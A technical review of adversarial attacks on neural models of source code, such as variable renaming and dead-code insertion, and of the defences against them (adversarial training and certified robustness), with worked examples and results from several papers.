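# Adversarial training and certified robustness for models of source code

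## Models of code, rewritten programs and the meaning of robustness

A model of code is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that takes a program's text as input and returns a prediction about it. Such a model is robust if its correct predictions stay the same when someone rewrites the program without changing its behavior, for example by renaming a variable or adding a line that never runs. Many models are not robust, and much of the research concerns two remedies. In adversarial training, the model learns from the most damaging rewrites that a search can find. Certification proves that no rewrite of a stated kind can change a given prediction.

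Three tasks recur in the experiments. In method naming, the model predicts a function's name from its body, which helps with code search and summaries. In type inference, it predicts what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or text, in languages where programmers don't have to declare it. In defect detection, it predicts whether a function contains a bug or a security hole.

A compiler uses a variable's name only to tell that variable from others, so renaming it consistently does not change what the program does. It can change a neural network's output, because programmers pick names that describe what the code is for, and the network learns during training to use the correlation between names and right answers. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier that recognises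 which of 104 programming exercises a C or C++ program solves. One program had a variable called `sushu`, the romanised Chinese for "prime number". When the researchers renamed it `maxindex`, the classifier got the program wrong.

The new name need not be exotic, either. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, changed `other` to `var0` in a Java method that compares two objects, and the prediction of code2vec, a widely cited method-naming network, went from `compareTo` to `getCount`. Nobody had picked `var0` to do harm. An attacker who does pick names for that purpose can get nearly any answer from some functions. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, started from the following Java function, which sorts an array of numbers (the comments are an addition for the reader):

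```java
void f(int[] array) {
    boolean swapped = true;
    // go on until a full pass makes no exchange
    for (int i = 0; i < array.length && swapped; i++) {
        swapped = false;
        // walk through the part not yet in order
        for (int j = 0; j < array.length-1-i; j++) {
            // two neighbours in the wrong order?
            if (array[j] > array[j+1]) {
                int temp = array[j];
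                // then exchange them
                array[j] = array[j+1];
                array[j+1] = temp;
                swapped = true;
            }
        }
    }
}
```

| Version of the function | Name predicted by code2vec | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `sort` | 98.54% |
| `array` becomes `ttypes` throughout | `contains` | 99.97% |
| `array` becomes `mstyleids` throughout | `get` | 99.99% |
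| Extra last line `int upperhexdigits;`, never used | `escape` | 100% |

All four versions sort the array. Yefet and colleagues first chose the wrong answers, then used the model's gradients to search for names that would produce them.

The search needs some guide because there are too many possible rewrites to try them all. A function with three variables and a vocabulary of 10,000 candidate names allows about 10,000³, or 10¹², renamings. At a thousand predictions a second, testing them all would take more than thirty years. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) give the general rule that the number of ways to rename a function's arguments is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the number of arguments, and other kinds of rewrite add to that total.

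### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the model's average error small:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(w,x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a program, $y$ is its correct answer, and $D$ is the distribution from which such pairs come. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over $D$, which in practice is taken over the training set. The model's weights, $w$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss, $L$, is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

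Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L(w,x',y)\Big]$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed rewrites of $x$, including $x$ itself, and $x'$ is any member of that set. For each program, the inner attack searches for the rewrite with the highest loss. The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that rewrite, and the search repeats, because the worst rewrite for the old weights may be harmless for the new ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted this min-max objective from earlier work on robust neural networks, and Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, applied a version of it to type inference at about the same time. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly over 10¹² candidates, so the model trains on the worst rewrite that the inner attack found, and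 a weak attack will underestimate the loss that training is meant to reduce.

Data augmentation replaces the maximum with an average. If $R(x)$ is a rule for drawing a rewrite of $x$ at random, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim R(x)}\big[\,L(w,x',y)\,\big]$$

Ordinary training, data augmentation and adversarial training minimize different losses. Suppose a program has three allowed versions, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on the original, 70% on the second and 8% on the third. With the usual loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, the three losses are 0.11, 0.36 and 2.53. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the original, 0.11. Data augmentation minimizes the average, 1.00, if it draws the versions evenly, and adversarial training minimizes the largest, 2.53. If there are instead 10,000 versions, one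 with a loss of 2.53 and the rest with 0.11, the average is still 0.11 to two decimals and a random draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the bad version, but the worst-case loss is still 2.53.

Code2vec is less robust to variable names chosen by a guided search than to random ones. When Yefet and colleagues replaced one variable in each method with names drawn at random, code2vec kept its correct answer on 34.10% of the methods. When their guided search chose the names, with the same number of tries, code2vec kept its correct answer on 6.00%.

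The literature uses the term "adversarial training" loosely. In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) reserve it for methods that generate new examples throughout training and look for those with the highest loss. They class training on a fixed set of examples as data augmentation, even if an attack produced them. By that standard, the "adversarial training" of Zhang and colleagues is data augmentation. They used their attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), to make 2,000 adversarial examples against a finished model, mixed these into the training set and trained a new model from scratch. MHM repeatedly picks a random identifier and proposes a random new name for it. It always accepts the change if this lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, and sometimes accepts it otherwise.

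Adversarial training reduced the MHM attack's success rate from 71.3% to 46.4% on a recurrent network that reads code as a sequence of tokens, and from 92.1% to 54.7% on ASTNN, a network that reads the program's syntax tree. Accuracy on unmodified programs rose from 92.9% to 94.0% on the first network and fell from 98.2% to 98.1% on the second. But the 2,000 adversarial examples reflect the old models' weaknesses, and roughly half the attacks on the new models still succeeded.

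### Which rewrites the attacker may use

The min-max objective comes from work on images, where the set $\Delta(x)$ is easy to write down because a single number defines it, the maximum change in brightness the attacker may make to each pixel. This limit is small enough that people see the same picture. Code has no equivalent limit because there is no name partway between `array` and `ttypes`, and a reader can see every edit.

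A small edit can also break a program. In the sorting function above, changing `<` to `<=` in the inner loop adds only one character but makes the program read past the end of the array. Renaming `array` requires edits in nine places but doesn't change what the program does.

Researchers therefore have to list the allowed rewrites one kind at a time. Rabin and colleagues use six:

- giving a variable a new name;
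- swapping two statements that do not depend on each other;
- inserting an unused string declaration;
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or the reverse;
- replacing a `switch` with a chain of `if` statements;
- inverting a true-or-false variable together with all its uses.

Each rewrite preserves a program's behavior only under certain conditions. A new name must not collide with an existing one, and swapping two statements requires program analysis to establish that they are independent. Yefet and colleagues used only renaming and dead code because both are safe without such analysis. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, went further, using 20 rules to change loops, branches, arithmetic and constants. Their attack, CODA, finds similar training programs from the class that the model ranks second, changes the target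 program's structure to resemble theirs, and then renames its variables using their variable names.

Some researchers also want the altered program to look like something a programmer would write. MHM once renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in a two-line function that checks whether a buffer is empty. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ALERT to avoid such names. ALERT takes candidate names from a pre-trained code model that predicts what fits the context. It substitutes them greedily, starting with the variables that matter most to the attacked model's prediction, and switches to a genetic search if the greedy one fails. In the buffer function, renaming `buffer` to `queue` was enough to change the prediction. Four programmers rated 100 altered programs on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave ALERT's names close to 4 on average and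 those of the original MHM about 2. Requiring natural names shrinks the set $\Delta(x)$, and a model may well be robust to plausible names but not to absurd ones. The right set depends on whether a person will read the code before the model does.

All these rewrites preserve the program's behaviour, but some tasks do not require this. In type inference, where a model predicts the type of a variable, replacing the constant 3 with 7 may change what the program computes, but the correct label is still "number". A study of type inference can therefore include rewrites that change the program's behaviour, as long as they preserve the label.

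Any claim of robustness applies only to a specified list of program rewrites. A model that is robust to every renaming may still fail when a `for` loop is rewritten as a `while` loop.

### Counting the errors

If a model is correct on 90 of 100 test programs, its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack then searches for allowed rewrites of those 90 programs that make the model err, and finds one for 30 of them. The model stays correct on the other 60 under every rewrite the attack tried, so its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate counts only the 90 programs the model originally got right, so it is 30 out of 90, or 33%. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, here 0.90 × 0.67 ≈ 0.60.

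Other ways of counting give different percentages for the same experiment. Suppose that 10 of the 90 programs have no local variable that the attack could rename, so they cannot be among the 30, and that rewriting also changes the model's answer on 5 of the 10 programs it originally got wrong.

| What goes into the count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caused, out of all programs | 30 / 100 | 30% |
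| Errors caused, out of programs first answered correctly (Zhang and colleagues, Tian and colleagues) | 30 / 90 | 33% |
| The same, without programs that lack a local variable (Yang, Shi and colleagues) | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Any change of answer, out of all rewritten programs (Rabin and colleagues, with one rewrite per program) | 35 / 100 | 35% |

The numerator of an attack's success rate should also include only altered programs that are still valid code. Zhang and colleagues tried an attack designed for English text on their recurrent network. The attack caused a wrong answer in 92.5% of cases, but only 11.1% of those altered programs were valid, so its real success rate was 10.3%.

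The success rate can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a defended model gets only 60 of the 100 programs right and the attack flips 6 of them. The success rate has dropped from 33% to 10%, but robust accuracy has also fallen, to 54%, and clean accuracy has lost 30 points. Any robustness figure therefore has to be reported with clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone predicts little about robustness. The five type-inference models that Bielik and Vechev trained with standard training had accuracies between 82.6% and 89.3%, and their robustness was between 44.9% and 52.4%.

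The results for vulnerability prediction are worse. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a network pre-trained on code and English text, to distinguish vulnerable functions from clean ones in two open-source C projects. It reached 63.76% accuracy, and ALERT succeeded on 53.62% of the eligible functions. Together, these figures imply a robust accuracy of about 30% on a yes-or-no question, or somewhat more if many functions had no variable to rename. Random guessing would score 50% on an evenly divided test set, and attacks would not lower that score.

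Method naming is mostly scored with F1, which gives credit for partly correct names. The score splits names into words and ignores their order, so `result_compute` fully matches `computeResult`. If the model predicts only `compute`, all of its words are correct (100% precision) but it has found only half of the true ones (50% recall), so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67%. A fall in F1 under attack therefore does not equal the share of programs on which the attack succeeds.

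### Failed attacks and proofs

Robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Yefet and colleagues allow their search a fixed number of steps, only two for code2vec, and count the attack as failed if it finds no harmful name by then, even though one may exist. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared searches by giving a version of MHM the same pool of natural names that ALERT uses. They tested both on GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also uses data flow, in the task of identifying a program's author. MHM succeeded on 32.11% of the programs, ALERT's greedy search alone on 46.79%, and ALERT with its genetic search added on 61.47%. Testing only with MHM would therefore suggest that about 68% of the correct answers were safe, but fewer than 39% withstood the stronger search.

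A wider set of rewrites lowers the figure again. On CodeBERT, averaged over five tasks, Tian and colleagues measured attack success rates of 38.48% for ALERT and 73.04% for CODA. This comparison mixes two causes, because CODA searches differently and is also allowed to change the program's structure. Results for the same attack also vary between studies. ALERT averaged 39.06% on CodeBERT across three tasks in its inventors' experiments, while *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports an average of 20.32%, also over three tasks. Success rates from separate papers can be compared only after checking the models, tasks and denominators.

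A certificate is a proof, for one program and one model, that no rewrite in the stated set changes the prediction, so it does not depend on any particular attack. When Yefet and colleagues wrote, they knew of no such guarantees for discrete inputs, and those for continuous inputs covered only networks with fewer than 100,000 weights, whereas code2vec has about 350 million. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) provides a recent example for code. Its method reports a certified radius $r$ and guarantees that the defended classifier returns the same class for every version of the program that differs in fewer than $r$ identifiers. The guarantee holds with confidence $1-\alpha$ because the method estimates some of the quantities in the proof by sampling. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, for example, the risk that the sampling has produced a false certificate is at most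 1%.

An attack gives an upper bound on the number of programs for which a model is both correct and safe, and a certificate gives a lower bound. In the example of 100 programs, the attack showed that this number is at most 60. If a proof method applied to the same model and the same set of rewrites certifies 45 correct answers, the true number is between 45 and 60. For the remaining 15 programs, the attack found no rewrite that breaks the model's answer and the proof failed, so only a better attack or a tighter proof can settle them.

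## Adversarial training against sequences of program rewrites

An attacker can apply a sequence of rewrites to the same program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained method-naming models to withstand such sequences, and they call an attacker who may make $k$ rewrites a $k$-adversary. They published a revised version of the work in 2022, with Henkel as first author. Henkel's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts* (2022), describes the method and the later experiments at length.

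In their opening example, a Java method walks through a list and returns the position of a given element. The model code2seq, a successor of code2vec, correctly names it `indexOfTarget`. Changing the prediction to `search` takes two rewrites, which add a logging line that prints "Begin search" and another that prints "Found".

Let $T$ be the set of available rewrites. Most of them need a parameter, such as the new name for a variable or the text to print. The $k$-adversary picks a sequence $q$ of $k$ rewrites from $T$ together with their parameters, and $q(x)$ is the program that results from applying them in order to $x$. If $Q^k$ is the set of all such sequences, the adversary looks for

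$$\max_{q\in Q^k} L(w,q(x),y)$$

In adversarial training, this maximum takes the place of the one over $\Delta(x)$.

### Sketches with holes

The adversary has to decide which rewrites to apply and which words to put into them. With eight kinds of rewrite there are only eight sequences of length one, but a single new name can come from a vocabulary of thousands. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore search the two separately. They first apply the rewrites without their parameters, which leaves a program with gaps, called a sketch. Henkel gives the example of a method that adds its parameter, `weight`, to a stored total. Renaming the parameter and adding a print statement produces this sketch:

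```java
public void incrementWeight(double HOLE_2) {
    this.weight += HOLE_2;
    System.out.println("HOLE_1");
}
```

Both occurrences of `HOLE_2` must receive the same name, and `HOLE_1` must receive a different word. The attack goes through every sequence of $k$ rewrites, builds the sketch for each, fills its holes with words that raise the model's loss, and keeps the finished program with the highest loss. If no rewrite raises the loss, it keeps the original.

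Ramakrishnan and colleagues filled the holes by adapting the gradient search of Yefet and colleagues. A gradient describes how the loss changes when a number changes slightly, so it can't be computed directly for a name. But a network's first layer converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking up a row in a table. Multiplying a one-hot vector $v$ by the table gives the same row. This vector has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. With the lookup written as a multiplication, the loss has a gradient with respect to $v$.

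The attack puts a temporary token $s$ into the hole of the sketch $z$, runs the model once, and computes

$$v' = v+\eta\,\nabla_v L(w,z[s],y),\qquad r=\arg\max_i v'_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is the word that goes into the hole. Let $g_i$ be the gradient's entry at word $i$. Replacing $s$ with word $i$ changes the loss by approximately $g_i-g_s$. Since $g_s$ is the same for every candidate, the word with the largest $g_i$ gives the largest estimated rise in the loss. If the entries were 0.2 for `count`, 1.7 for `search` and −0.4 for `total`, $r$ would be `search`.

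One gradient computation ranks the whole vocabulary. Yefet and colleagues considered taking the gradient at the embedding instead and then finding the nearest real word, but that word may not be the best choice.

The ranking is only approximate, because replacing one word with another is not a small change. When a program has several holes, the ranking also ignores how the new words affect each other. Yefet and colleagues check each new name against the model and try again if it fails, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues take a single step.

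### How hard the exact search is

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of rewrites is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long that takes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem.

The proof starts from a problem about finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string letter by letter, move from state to state, and accept or reject the string at the end. Deciding whether any string exists that $m$ given automata all accept is known to be PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and also PSPACE-hard. The proof turns this problem into an attack on a program:

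1. The program has one variable per automaton, and assigns to each the automaton's starting state.
2. One rewrite takes a letter as its parameter and replaces every assigned state with the state that the automaton reaches after reading that letter. A sequence of rewrites therefore spells out a string.
3. Another rewrite changes nothing, so that the sequence can also represent shorter strings.
4. The loss is 1 if every variable holds an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

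The highest possible loss is 1 exactly when some string is accepted by all $m$ automata. If such a string exists and each automaton has at most $n$ states, the shortest one has length at most $n^m$, so the proof sets $k=n^m$.

This result has little bearing on the attacks in the experiments, where $k$ is 1 or 5. The proof also uses a rewrite that changes the values the program assigns, and a loss that does not come from a neural network. With $k=1$ and one hole per sketch, an attacker could try every word. Seven of the eight rewrites leave a hole, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words would require about 70,000 predictions per program, or 70 seconds at a thousand predictions a second. That is practical for attacking one program, but repeating it for 150,000 training programs in each of ten passes through the data would take more than three years.

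### Two shortcuts for training

There are $8^k$ rewrite sequences of length $k$, which is 8 for $k=1$ and 32,768 for $k=5$. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train only with $k=1$ and then test whether the model also withstands longer sequences.

Their other shortcut concerns the format of the programs. Rewriting tools work on a program's syntax tree, but the networks read tokens or paths through the tree. Calling an external tool and converting the result at every training step would be very slow. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore generate all the sketches once, before training begins. If $S_x$ is the stored set of sketches for program $x$, and $R$ is the set of possible fillings, the training objective becomes

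$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in S_x,\;r\in R} L(w,z[r],y)\Big]$$

The objective takes the maximum over both the sketches and the fillings, so the model trains on the worst filling that the gradient step finds. The procedure still takes a lot of computation, because each program needs up to seven gradient computations to fill the holes and eight predictions to compare the finished programs before the ordinary training step.

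Generating the sketches in advance weakens the attack because the tool randomly picks which one variable a renaming sketch changes and whether dead code goes at the beginning or the end of the method. During training, the attack can choose the new name but not the variable or the position. Later inner attacks also choose the variable and the position.

### The eight rewrites and their effect

The experiments use two networks, seq2seq and code2seq. Seq2seq is a recurrent network that takes a method as input in the form of a sequence of word fragments. Code2seq uses a sample of paths through the syntax tree, each of which connects two leaves, such as two variable names. The four datasets are java-small (from the work on code2seq), the Java and Python parts of CodeSearchNet (csn/java and csn/python), and the Python collection py150. Each has about half a million methods or more, and from each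 Ramakrishnan and colleagues drew 150,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing.

The table shows how many F1 points each normally trained model loses when each rewrite is applied separately, first with a random word in the hole and then with a word chosen using the gradient. Without an attack, seq2seq has an F1 of 37.8 on java-small and code2seq has 41.4.

| Rewrite | seq2seq, random / gradient | code2seq, random / gradient |
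|---|---|---|
| Add a declaration inside `if (false)` | 4.0 / 7.7 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 10.2 |
| Wrap the method in `try`/`catch` | 2.5 / 9.4 | 1.4 / 7.8 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 / 5.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Replace `true` or `false` with a comparison | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
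| Unroll a `while` loop by one step (no hole) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

Rewrites that add new words to the program cause most of the drop in the model's score. Renaming a parameter or local variable has almost no effect if the new name is random, but lowers the score by 2 to 5 points if the attacker uses the gradient to choose the name.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call all eight rewrites semantics-preserving, but at least two change what the program does. Adding a print statement changes the output, and in Henkel's example of the `try`/`catch` rewrite, the added code silently discards any error that the method raises. These rewrites still preserve the label, since a method that finds an element's position should have the same name with or without a log message.

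The full attack with $k=1$ may use any of the eight rewrites. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it as trying all eight and keeping the most harmful, while Henkel describes an attacker who picks the rewrite at random and searches only for the word. The test results fit Ramakrishnan and colleagues' description. On java-small, the eight rewrites used singly lower seq2seq's score by 4.3 points on average, and the most harmful lowers it by 9.4, but the full attack lowers it by 14.5. Choosing rewrites at random would lower the score by about the average amount, so the attack must have picked the most harmful rewrite for each program.

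### What adversarial training gains

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared four ways of training:

- Normal training uses only the original programs.
- Augmentation adds one randomly rewritten copy of each program, drawn once before training.
- Random filling follows the adversarial procedure but puts random words into the holes.
- Gradient filling is the full method, with words chosen to raise the loss.

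Each cell below gives the F1 on unmodified programs and then the F1 under the gradient-based attack with $k=1$.

| Model and dataset | Normal | Augmentation | Random filling | Gradient filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, java-small | 37.8 / 23.3 | 38.8 / 27.8 | 40.0 / 27.5 | 40.7 / 32.0 |
| seq2seq, csn/java | 32.3 / 17.2 | 32.6 / 21.4 | 38.1 / 30.1 | 37.8 / 32.8 |
| seq2seq, csn/python | 28.9 / 16.2 | 29.8 / 20.9 | 36.6 / 29.8 | 36.2 / 32.2 |
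| seq2seq, py150 | 34.3 / 22.0 | 33.7 / 24.0 | 41.8 / 33.4 | 41.8 / 37.1 |
| code2seq, java-small | 41.4 / 24.6 | 42.3 / 23.4 | 42.3 / 28.1 | 43.6 / 31.6 |
| code2seq, csn/java | 39.2 / 19.6 | 39.4 / 19.7 | 40.0 / 23.5 | 40.6 / 27.5 |
| code2seq, csn/python | 37.4 / 21.0 | 36.8 / 20.8 | 37.6 / 22.5 | 37.3 / 23.8 |
| code2seq, py150 | 39.7 / 23.7 | 39.7 / 24.4 | 40.0 / 26.6 | 40.2 / 29.5 |

Gradient filling gives the highest F1 under attack for both models on all four datasets. On average, it improves on normal training by about 14 points for seq2seq and 6 for code2seq. On unmodified programs, F1 declines only for code2seq on csn/python, by 0.1 points, while seq2seq improves by 3 to 7.5 points.

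Choosing the words by gradient accounts for only part of this gain. On csn/python, choosing them at random raises seq2seq's F1 under attack by 13.5 points, compared with 16.0 for choosing them by gradient. Across the four datasets, choosing by gradient adds 2.4 to 4.5 points over random choice for seq2seq and 1.3 to 4.0 for code2seq. This addition is roughly half of the total gain for code2seq and for seq2seq on java-small, but only 15% to 25% for seq2seq on the other three datasets.

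Gradient filling looks more useful when robustness is separated from general improvement. On csn/python, seq2seq's F1 on unmodified programs rises from 28.9 to 36.6 with random filling and to 36.2 with gradient filling. About 7 of the 16 points that gradient filling gains under attack therefore come from the model being better at naming methods in general. The attack lowers F1 by 12.7 points after normal training, 6.8 after random filling and 4.0 after gradient filling, so the drop is about 40% smaller with gradient filling than with random filling.

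The reason random filling does so much better than augmentation is less clear. In the 2020 procedure, random filling still compares eight sketches and trains on the one with the highest loss, so it searches for the worst case among rewrites, though not among words. It also exposes the model to more variety, because augmentation uses a single fixed rewrite of each program throughout training. Either difference could explain the 9-point gap on csn/python. A run that drew a new random sketch and a new random word at each step would separate the two causes. If Henkel's description of a randomly chosen rewrite is accurate for training, random filling already worked this way, and most of seq2seq's gain came from variety without any search for the worst case.

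Ramakrishnan and colleagues say in the abstract of the later version that robust training beat augmentation in every evaluation. This is true of gradient filling, but random filling scored slightly lower than augmentation for seq2seq on java-small (27.5 against 27.8), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### From one rewrite to five

Models trained against one rewrite are also fairly robust to five. On csn/java, the attack with $k=5$ reduces the normally trained seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8. After adversarial training with $k=1$, the same attack reduces the score from 37.8 to 29.7. Going from one rewrite to five lowers the adversarially trained model's score by a further 3.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the normally trained model.

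Henkel reports that the attack with $k=5$ lowers seq2seq's F1, averaged over the four datasets, by 21.3 points after normal training and 9.4 after adversarial training. For code2seq, the losses are 24.1 and 16.7 points. Henkel says the adversarially trained seq2seq and code2seq models retain 56% and 31% more of their original performance, but these percentages are reductions in the loss. Seq2seq's improvement is larger when measured by the share of average F1 retained, which is about 36% after normal training and 76% after adversarial training.

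The attack tried only a random sample of the 32,768 sequences, so these figures are upper bounds on robustness. The choice of words matters more than the number of rewrites, at least in this range, because one rewrite with a gradient-chosen word often did more damage than five with random words.

The sequences of five rewrites use the same eight kinds of rewrite as the training did. The experiment therefore shows that robustness extends to longer sequences, but not whether it extends to other kinds of rewrite, because none were held out of training. For example, a model trained on thousands of useless print statements may have learned to ignore print statements.

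Training and testing also use the same one-step search for words, so a better search may find words that both missed. Gao, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, later reported an attack significantly more effective than earlier ones, including against models with defences.

### Why code2seq gains less

After normal training, code2seq outperforms seq2seq on unmodified programs and also has the higher F1 under attack on all four datasets. Henkel therefore calls it naturally more robust. But code2seq loses more points to the attack than seq2seq does (16.8 against 14.5 on java-small, for example), so whether it is more robust depends on the measure. After adversarial training, seq2seq has the higher F1 under attack on every dataset, by as much as 8.4 points on csn/python.

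Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the syntax paths are responsible, because one rewrite can alter many paths at once. Suppose a method's tree has 20 leaves, and one variable occupies 5 of them. Renaming the variable changes 25% of the leaves, but it changes 85 of the 190 possible paths between leaves, or about 45%, because those paths start or end at one of the five.

They did not test this conjecture. It is also incomplete, because counting changed inputs does not capture how a recurrent network like seq2seq carries the influence of a changed token to the rest of the sequence. More than half of the difference on csn/python has another source. Adversarial training improved seq2seq's score under attack by 13.2 points more than code2seq's, and 7.4 of those points correspond to seq2seq's greater improvement on unmodified programs. Seq2seq had more room to improve because it started 8.5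 points behind.

### Other datasets and languages

Henkel tested the models on unmodified code from a dataset they had not trained on. For seq2seq, adversarial training helped in all four same-language pairings of training and test datasets. The model trained on py150 and tested on csn/python gained the most, rising from 20.0 to 31.9. The average gain was 5.5 points, about the same as the 5.8 points seq2seq gained on its own test sets, so the improvement in method naming carries over to code from other sources. Code2seq gained between 0.6 and 2.5 points in three pairings and lost 0.1 in the fourth. Henkel compared only normal and adversarial training in this test, so the results don't show whether random filling would have done as well.

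Adversarial training had mixed effects when models were tested on a language they were not trained on. Henkel ran this test only on seq2seq, because code2seq cannot directly process a language other than the one it trained on. Adversarial training raised F1 in all four cases where a model trained on Python was tested on Java, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. From Java to Python, it lowered F1 by about 3 points on average, which Henkel interprets as a negative effect in that direction. But the adversarially trained model from java-small improved on both Python datasets, by 2.9 and 0.8 points. Both declines, of 5.8 and 9.3 points, came from the model trained on csn/java, so they may be due to that dataset or training run rather than the direction of transfer.

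## Improving the attack used inside training

In the training procedure of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the inner attack uses gradients to choose a variable's new name but picks the variable at random. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the attack chooses both the variable and its new name. Later work moved the attack to an earlier stage of training or applied it to embeddings instead of names.

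### Choosing the place and the word together

Srikant and colleagues define a site as a place where the attacker can change the program. A site can be a variable, with all its occurrences, or a gap between two lines where a print statement would fit. They use six of the eight rewrites from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, leaving out the `try`/`catch` block and the unrolled loop. The attacker may change at most $k$ sites.

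Let $z_i$ be 1 if the attack changes position $i$ of the program and 0 if it does not, and let $u_i$ be the one-hot vector of the new word at that position. The rewritten program is then

$$x'=(1-z)\cdot x+z\cdot u$$

where the multiplication goes position by position. Finding the best $z$ and $u$ is a search over a huge number of yes-or-no choices. Srikant and colleagues relax it by allowing every entry to take any value between 0 and 1:

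$$\max_{z,u}\;L\big(w,(1-z)\cdot x+z\cdot u,\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i z_i\le k,\quad \sum_j u_{ij}=1,\quad z_i,u_{ij}\in[0,1]$$

The sum over $z$ counts each site once. Suppose $z$ is 0.6 at the variable `count`, and $u$ is split evenly between `search` and `total`. The network receives a blend of 40% `count`, 30% `search` and 30% `total`. No program contains such a blend, but the network can process it because multiplying it by the embedding table gives a weighted average of three rows.

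The attack now has a gradient for the site as well as for the word. It takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, and repeats. Finally, it samples sites and words, using the entries as probabilities, so the final example is again a real program.

Two refinements make the search more effective. Alternating optimization updates the sites while holding the words fixed, then updates the words while holding the sites fixed. Smoothing replaces each gradient with an average over ten nearby points, because the loss changes so abruptly that a single point's gradient can be misleading. On a Python method named `__call__`, when the site was chosen at random, the attack renamed `key` to `save`, and the model still predicted `call`. The site search picked the argument `a` instead, but renaming it to `copies` also failed. With smoothing, the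 attack renamed `a` to `datetime`, and the prediction changed to `create`.

Srikant and colleagues attacked a seq2seq model on 2,800 Python functions from py150 whose names it had predicted entirely correctly. They measured success as the share of correct words in the predicted names that the attack turned into errors. With one site, the rate was 19.87% for a random site, 23.16% with alternating optimization and 30.25% with smoothing added. The corresponding rates with five sites were 37.50%, 43.53% and 51.68%. About two-thirds of the gain at one site therefore came with adding smoothing rather than from choosing the site. They did not try smoothing the word search at a random site, so the separate contribution of smoothing is unknown.

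They then used the attacks inside training. The table gives the success rate of each test attack, with one site.

| Attack used in training | Random site | Chosen site | Chosen site, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| Random site | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| Chosen site, smoothed | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

Training on the strongest attack lowers all three success rates the most, including that of the random-site attack, which was not used in that training. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the random-site training in this comparison may have been a weak version of the original. It reduced the random-site attack's success rate by only 1.9 percentage points. On the same dataset, though with a different measure, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reduced the F1 lost to their attack from 12.3 points to 4.7. Srikant and colleagues also give no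 clean scores for the adversarially trained models, which makes the success rates hard to judge.

### Attacks during pre-training

Many models of code first learn from unlabelled programs and only then train on a task, a stage called fine-tuning. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, attack the model in both stages. Their pre-training is contrastive, which means that the network sees two versions of a program, called views, and learns to give them similar vectors while keeping other programs' vectors apart. An earlier system, ContraCode, makes the views by random rewriting. Jia and colleagues add an adversarial view:

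$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{x'}\,\ell(x,x'),\qquad \min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,x_{\text{rand}})+\ell(x_{\text{rand}},x_{\text{adv}})\big]$$

The contrastive loss $\ell$ is small when two programs' vectors are more similar to each other than to those of the rest of the batch. The inner attack searches for a rewrite whose vector is far from the original's, so it doesn't need the correct answer $y$. It picks a site at random and uses gradients to choose the word to put there, and the result is a real program.

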